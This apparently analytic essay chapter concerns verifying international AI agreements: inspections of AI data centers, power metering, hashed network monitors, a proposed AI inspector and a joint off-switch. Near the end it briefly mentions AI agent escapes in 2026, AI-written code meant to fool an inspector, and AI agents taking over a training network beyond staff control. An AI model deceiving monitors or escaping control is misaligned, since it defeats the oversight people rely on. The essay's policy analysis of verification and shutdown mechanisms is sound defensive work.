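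Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without giving anything up, that bind nobody and that can't be checked. The Shenzhen meeting produced something close to this. On 20 November, Bessent told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Both leaders may have meant it, but an outsider can't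 learn much from the agreement, because a leader who planned to ignore the rule could have agreed just as easily.

The odds used earlier for judging a site also show how much a declaration should change an analyst's estimate. In this example, which uses invented percentages, the analyst again starts from a 5 percent chance that the owner is planning a breakout. If 90 percent of innocent owners and 80 percent of owners planning a breakout would issue a vague assurance, receiving one lowers the estimate only to about 4.5 percent. The rival could instead ask for the full form, with entries that outsiders can partly check. If 70 percent of innocent owners but only 20 percent of planners would complete it, a completed form lowers the estimate to about 1.5 percent, and a refusal raises it to about 12 percent. The response to the form is more informative because planners would find the form harder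 to complete than innocent owners would.

Much of that difference depends on the risk of exposure. Satellites can expose a false entry about capacity or large fuel tanks, and sometimes about cover. They can't show what the chips are being used for, so a dishonest owner could fill in the other eight fields truthfully and lie about the purpose.

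## Checking a declaration without giving away secrets

A rival who wants to verify the owner's declaration will ask to inspect the site, but an inspector who confirms that it has only two days' supply of diesel also learns where the diesel is stored.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because inspectors would also see things that would help their own side in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its good behavior by letting inspectors go anywhere. A workable agreement needs monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it, but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned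 than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring catches a violation, $G$ what a state gains by cheating undetected and $L$ what it loses if caught. Cheating doesn't pay when

$$\tau > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain from cheating undetected is a third of the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch 25 percent of violations. Suppose the inspected state can safely allow inspections that catch up to 40 percent. Any inspection that catches between 25 and 40 percent would then suit both sides. If the gain is instead three times the loss, as it might be for a rival who believes that a breakout would bring permanent dominance, inspectors need to catch 75 percent, and no inspection is both good enough and safe enough. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always reach an agreement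 if inspections revealed nothing useful in a war, however tempting it was to cheat, which is a good reason to look for checks that reveal less.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what happens when no such check exists. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programs, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programs. The same office guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but it obstructed the visits, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. The owner of an AI site who obstructed inspectors for fear of sabotage could look guilty in the same way.

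The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. The United States first proposed inspecting any missile facility at any time, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at one production plant that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another instrument used under the treaty. It measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. No comparable physical measurement distinguishes a dangerous AI system from a harmless one.

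### Where AI sites fall

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 military technologies on two scales. The first, adapted from Jervis, is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. This depends on whether the two look different, whether they are developed and deployed in the same way, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors examining one use also learn about many others.

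Military nuclear technology is hard to tell from civilian, so inspections have to be intrusive. But nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept such inspections without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces. Anti-satellite weapons are also hard to tell from civilian technology, and that technology has many uses. When the superpowers discussed banning these weapons from the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. American officials thought that a ban would need inspections, and that inspections would expose too much else. The talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe call technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used the "dead zone" for arms control. They put AI in it and expect efforts to control military AI to fail.

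An AI site's protection and its use fall at opposite ends of the first scale. Tunnels and large fuel stores look different from ordinary construction and take months or years to build. It is very hard to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same halls can train a commercial model or run automated research, and the owner can switch between them by loading different software. Development overlaps too, since a model that can do a programmer's job may also be able to do much of a researcher's. Only deployment offers even a weak clue, because an owner preparing a breakout may stop selling its best models.

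On the second scale, AI as a whole is highly integrated, but a single campus may not be. Inspecting a cloud campus that serves banks, hospitals and the armed forces would expose all of them. A campus that only trains models is more like an enrichment plant, expensive and separate. It still belongs in the middle of the scale rather than at the bottom, because an inspector who learned its training methods could use them in any field, including weapons. Its protection should therefore be fairly easy to check, but its use is at the edge of the dead zone.

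The owner can better protect its privacy under close monitoring by building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology in the dead zone should make rules about behavior, whose effects they can observe, instead of limiting what others possess. They accept that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for many uses of AI, but a rival that fears a breakout expects that it will be too late to respond by then.

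### Checks from the fence to the code

The table lists five checks from least to most intrusive.

| Check | Declared facts it can confirm | What it gives away | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat readings from outside | Capacity, and whether the site is running | Little, if the rival gets only daily averages | Instruments exist, but sharing meter data needs an agreement |
| Visits to the perimeter and plant rooms | Depth of cover, grid link, stored fuel, building controls | Weak points in the power and cooling | Feasible now, but the United States and China have no agreement on visits |
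| Managed access to the halls | Rough number of chips, layout of the network | Chip models and network design | Feasible in part, also without an agreement |
| Sealed network monitor | What leaves the site by cable | Fingerprints of the traffic, and perhaps its volume | A published design |
| AI inspector | Purpose, including whether AI runs the research | In principle, only a verdict | Speculative |

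A meter on the grid connection and another on the gas plant would confirm the example campus's declared 1,000 megawatts better than counting fans in satellite images. The owner should avoid sharing second-by-second readings, because a saboteur could use them to see whether an attack on the training run had worked. A daily average sent a week late would confirm capacity just as well.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more ambitious use of power sensors. The owner would declare all the work its chips had done, and the rival would check whether that work accounted for the electricity used. This would give some evidence of use as well as capacity, but nobody can yet predict a job's power consumption accurately enough. A 5 percent error at the example campus would leave 25,000 of its 500,000 chips unaccounted for. In a year, those 25,000 chips could do about $8 \times 10^{26}$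 calculations, close to the $10^{27}$ at which the draft security norm requires its strictest protection.

Plant rooms are the best place to check protection. A visitor can measure the fuel tanks, see whether the switchgear connects to the grid and find out whether suppliers can still maintain the chillers remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and impossible to do continuously. The gaps between inspections matter little for burial or large fuel stores, since an owner could hardly complete either unnoticed between two annual visits. But interceptors can arrive in days, so the rival would still need satellites to watch for them.

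A video tour may be enough for some questions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses using live tours, in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera, to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they were. It rates these tours as fairly well established, moderately effective and fairly invasive. The auditor can't recruit staff or leave a listening device behind, but has to trust that the pictures come from the right building.

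### Inside the halls

Under managed access, inspectors see what they need to answer an agreed question, and the owner covers the rest. Random sampling limits how much they have to see. If the campus has 7,000 racks of chips and 2 percent of them break the agreement, inspectors who check 150 racks at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The owner can keep the other 6,850 racks closed. Sampling works much less well for finding a single hidden cable, which might be all the owner needs to get results out. If the cable runs from one rack, inspectors who check 150 racks have only a 2 percent chance of finding it.

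Companies may object more strongly than governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centers, but notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing its trade secrets. The paper therefore recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Brundage and colleagues consider the most demanding audits not yet feasible. The top level of their framework, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring to catch active deception.

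A monitor on the cables could keep checking traffic after the inspectors leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would handle all the traffic between the chips and the outside world. For each piece of data, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically work out the original. The rival receives only the hashes, while the owner stores the data. The rival can later pick any hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results without showing them to the rival. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

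Each side will suspect the other of tampering with the device, so the design doesn't rely on any processor that both have to trust. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the rival, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device also rewrites the parts of the traffic where the owner could hide a message, such as the exact timing, using random numbers that the two sides generate together.

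The monitor would not prevent an intelligence recursion, because undeclared work could continue inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of that work from leaving through the monitored cables. The rival might learn of the work only when the owner tried to use the results, and by then the owner could be far ahead. The design also assumes that someone has physically checked the building for other ways to get data out, which brings back the problem of the single hidden cable. To catch the work as it happens, the rival would need monitors between the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both these monitors and the methods for analyzing their data as unfinished research.

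Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A government could afford to build one before any agreement exists. Storing a busy site's traffic for as long as the agreement required would cost the site's owner more than the device, and the owner would have to protect the stored data from theft.

### The AI inspector

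*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests letting a rival's representative study records in a controlled room, under the owner's supervision, and leave with only what they remember. A good researcher could still memorize the most valuable idea in those records. The AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, because it would report only whether the project was destabilizing, and the owner could then erase its memory.

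The size of the report limits what a dishonest inspector could leak. A weekly yes-or-no verdict adds up to 52 bits a year, while the model weights at the example campus take up 16 trillion bits. The inspector therefore couldn't leak the model through its verdicts, even if the rival had designed it to do so.

The inspector can judge only the records it sees. An owner running a secret project would show it the code for a different one, so the rival would also need monitors to confirm that the records were complete. Both governments would then have to trust the inspector. The rival could supply one trained to look for flaws that a saboteur could use, and the owner could supply one trained to overlook certain projects. The governments could choose a published model together, but nobody can yet reliably rule out hidden behavior in a large model. The owner might also have much better AI than the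 inspector and use it to write code that looks harmless. After the escapes of 2026, a company may not want any agent it didn't build near its training network.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls AI-assisted verification under-explored and says it depends on favorable progress in both AI capabilities and safety. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful and describe the research since the original proposal as early but promising. In either case, a government that needs to check a rival's site this year will have to use people rather than AI.

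### How far checks on protection can reassure

The first two checks can use existing methods to confirm a facility's depth, grid connection and fuel. Confirming what the chips are doing requires the least developed methods, so governments will probably agree on protection first. Whether that would calm a rival depends on how long the rival can safely wait.

Suppose an intelligence recursion needs $T$ months to produce a decisive advantage, and the rival needs $R$ months to decide on an attack and stop the work. The rival can wait until month $T - R$ before acting. If $T$ is 12 and the site is easy to disable, so that $R$ is 1, the rival can wait until month 11. If burial and stored fuel raised $R$ to 6, the rival would have to act by month 6, on much weaker evidence. Inspectors who confirm that the site has neither burial nor stored fuel therefore give the rival five more months to find out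 that it was wrong. They can confirm this without learning anything about the owner's intentions.

But the rival doesn't know when the 12 months began. If nobody is checking use, a recursion could be in its tenth month before anyone outside suspects it. Checks on protection alone may be enough for a rival that has good spies or can see the owner selling its newest models in large volumes, but not for a rival without such evidence. The checks also reassure less if the owner keeps copies of the model at other sites with enough chips to continue. And a government that would never dare to attack gains little from checks showing that it could.

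The most useful thing to learn about how a facility is used is whether AI is running the research without people. Staff know this, and governments can ask them without waiting for new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs and interviews as relatively simple, and the programs as ready to use, though it is unclear how well either works when staff are loyal or good at lying. An owner could let a few randomly chosen researchers answer a short list of agreed questions. They might lie, but hiding a large project would require many people to tell the same lie.

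Even a perfect check of one site would cover only part of the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and sorts them by target into four groups. Only one group is for checking how owners use declared chips. The others deal with secret projects, organizations known to do risky research, and the wider spread of the technology.

### What visitors could tell an attacker

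Owners will object that inspections help the rival choose targets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think this made sense, because access to the bases could have given the United States targeting information. Vaynman and Volpe add that what inspectors learn can help a saboteur in peacetime.

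A rival can already learn from satellite images and permits where an AI site is and how it is laid out. A missile planner could probably choose the targets at the example campus today, and would learn almost nothing more from a visit to the perimeter.

The reply is much weaker for plant rooms. A hacker who wants to stop the chillers needs to know who made their controllers, which software they run and how the supplier connects to them, none of which shows up in a photograph. A saboteur would want to know whether the owner keeps a spare transformer. Visitors can also meet staff and perhaps recruit one.

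The reply fails completely for a buried site, because rock hides the position of the halls and the route of the cooling water. An inspector who measures the rock cover also learns how big a bomb would have to be to penetrate it. Buried sites are also the ones a rival most wants to visit. At the Emirati campus, anything an inspector from one of the great powers learned might also reach Iran.

Neutral inspectors could help if they reported only whether each entry in the declaration was correct. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party that reveals nothing else would, in principle, remove the trade-off. But both sides have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives an owner good reason not to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would impose criminal penalties on staff who leak. That might deter an inspector who wanted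 to sell secrets, but not one whose government had ordered the leak.

An owner does not have to trust anyone to limit the secrets an inspection reveals. It can set the inspectors' route in advance, cover the manufacturers' names on the equipment, and let inspectors measure the fuel tanks without seeing the pipes.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Under MAIM, the rival is supposed to know some of what an attacker could learn, because deterrence requires that it be able to stop the work. An owner could accept this openly by leaving certain parts exposed, most simply by keeping cooling towers on the surface and halls without overhead cover. The rival can check these by satellite, without special equipment inside the site. To exploit them, it would have to use missiles and risk a war, so it is unlikely to do so merely to slow down a competitor.

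Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a joint off-switch, which would make stopping the work far less violent, but they don't explain how it would operate. The main question is who can press it. If either government can stop a site alone, the one behind will be tempted to do so whenever the other is about to finish a model. If both have to agree, the owner's government can refuse, which makes the switch useless in the case it was meant for.

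One compromise would let either government order a 72-hour pause of a suspicious project in the other country, provided that it stopped an equal share of its own computing at the same time. It would have time to demand an explanation, but couldn't keep working at full capacity to catch up. If the example campus were serving customers, the pause would cost it roughly $80 million to $100 million in revenue. The arrangement is fair only if both sides have about as much to lose. A government whose AI industry was already failing might order pauses repeatedly, so the agreement would have to limit the number each year.

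Owners would have strong reasons to refuse a switch that lets a foreign government shut down their campus. It would give hackers and terrorists a single point of attack for shutting down the campus, and customers may not sign contracts with a company that a foreign government can turn off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises caution with monitoring devices that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any action. Including a neutral government in the decision would make abuse less likely, but it would also delay action, and the rival might not think it had time to wait.

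The rival has its own reason to doubt the switch, because an owner planning a breakout could copy the model to an undeclared site beforehand or wire part of the campus around the switch. A yearly test, with both governments watching the power meters, would reveal the rewiring unless the owner had built a bypass to connect later.

Owners might more readily accept a switch that protects against a danger they share with the rival. If AI agents took over part of the training network and the staff couldn't stop them, the company would want a power cutoff that the agents couldn't block. Engineers would have to keep that switch entirely separate from the network, and a foreign government could have a say in its use without any access to the company's computers. The company would still have to trust the foreign government to use it only in such an emergency.
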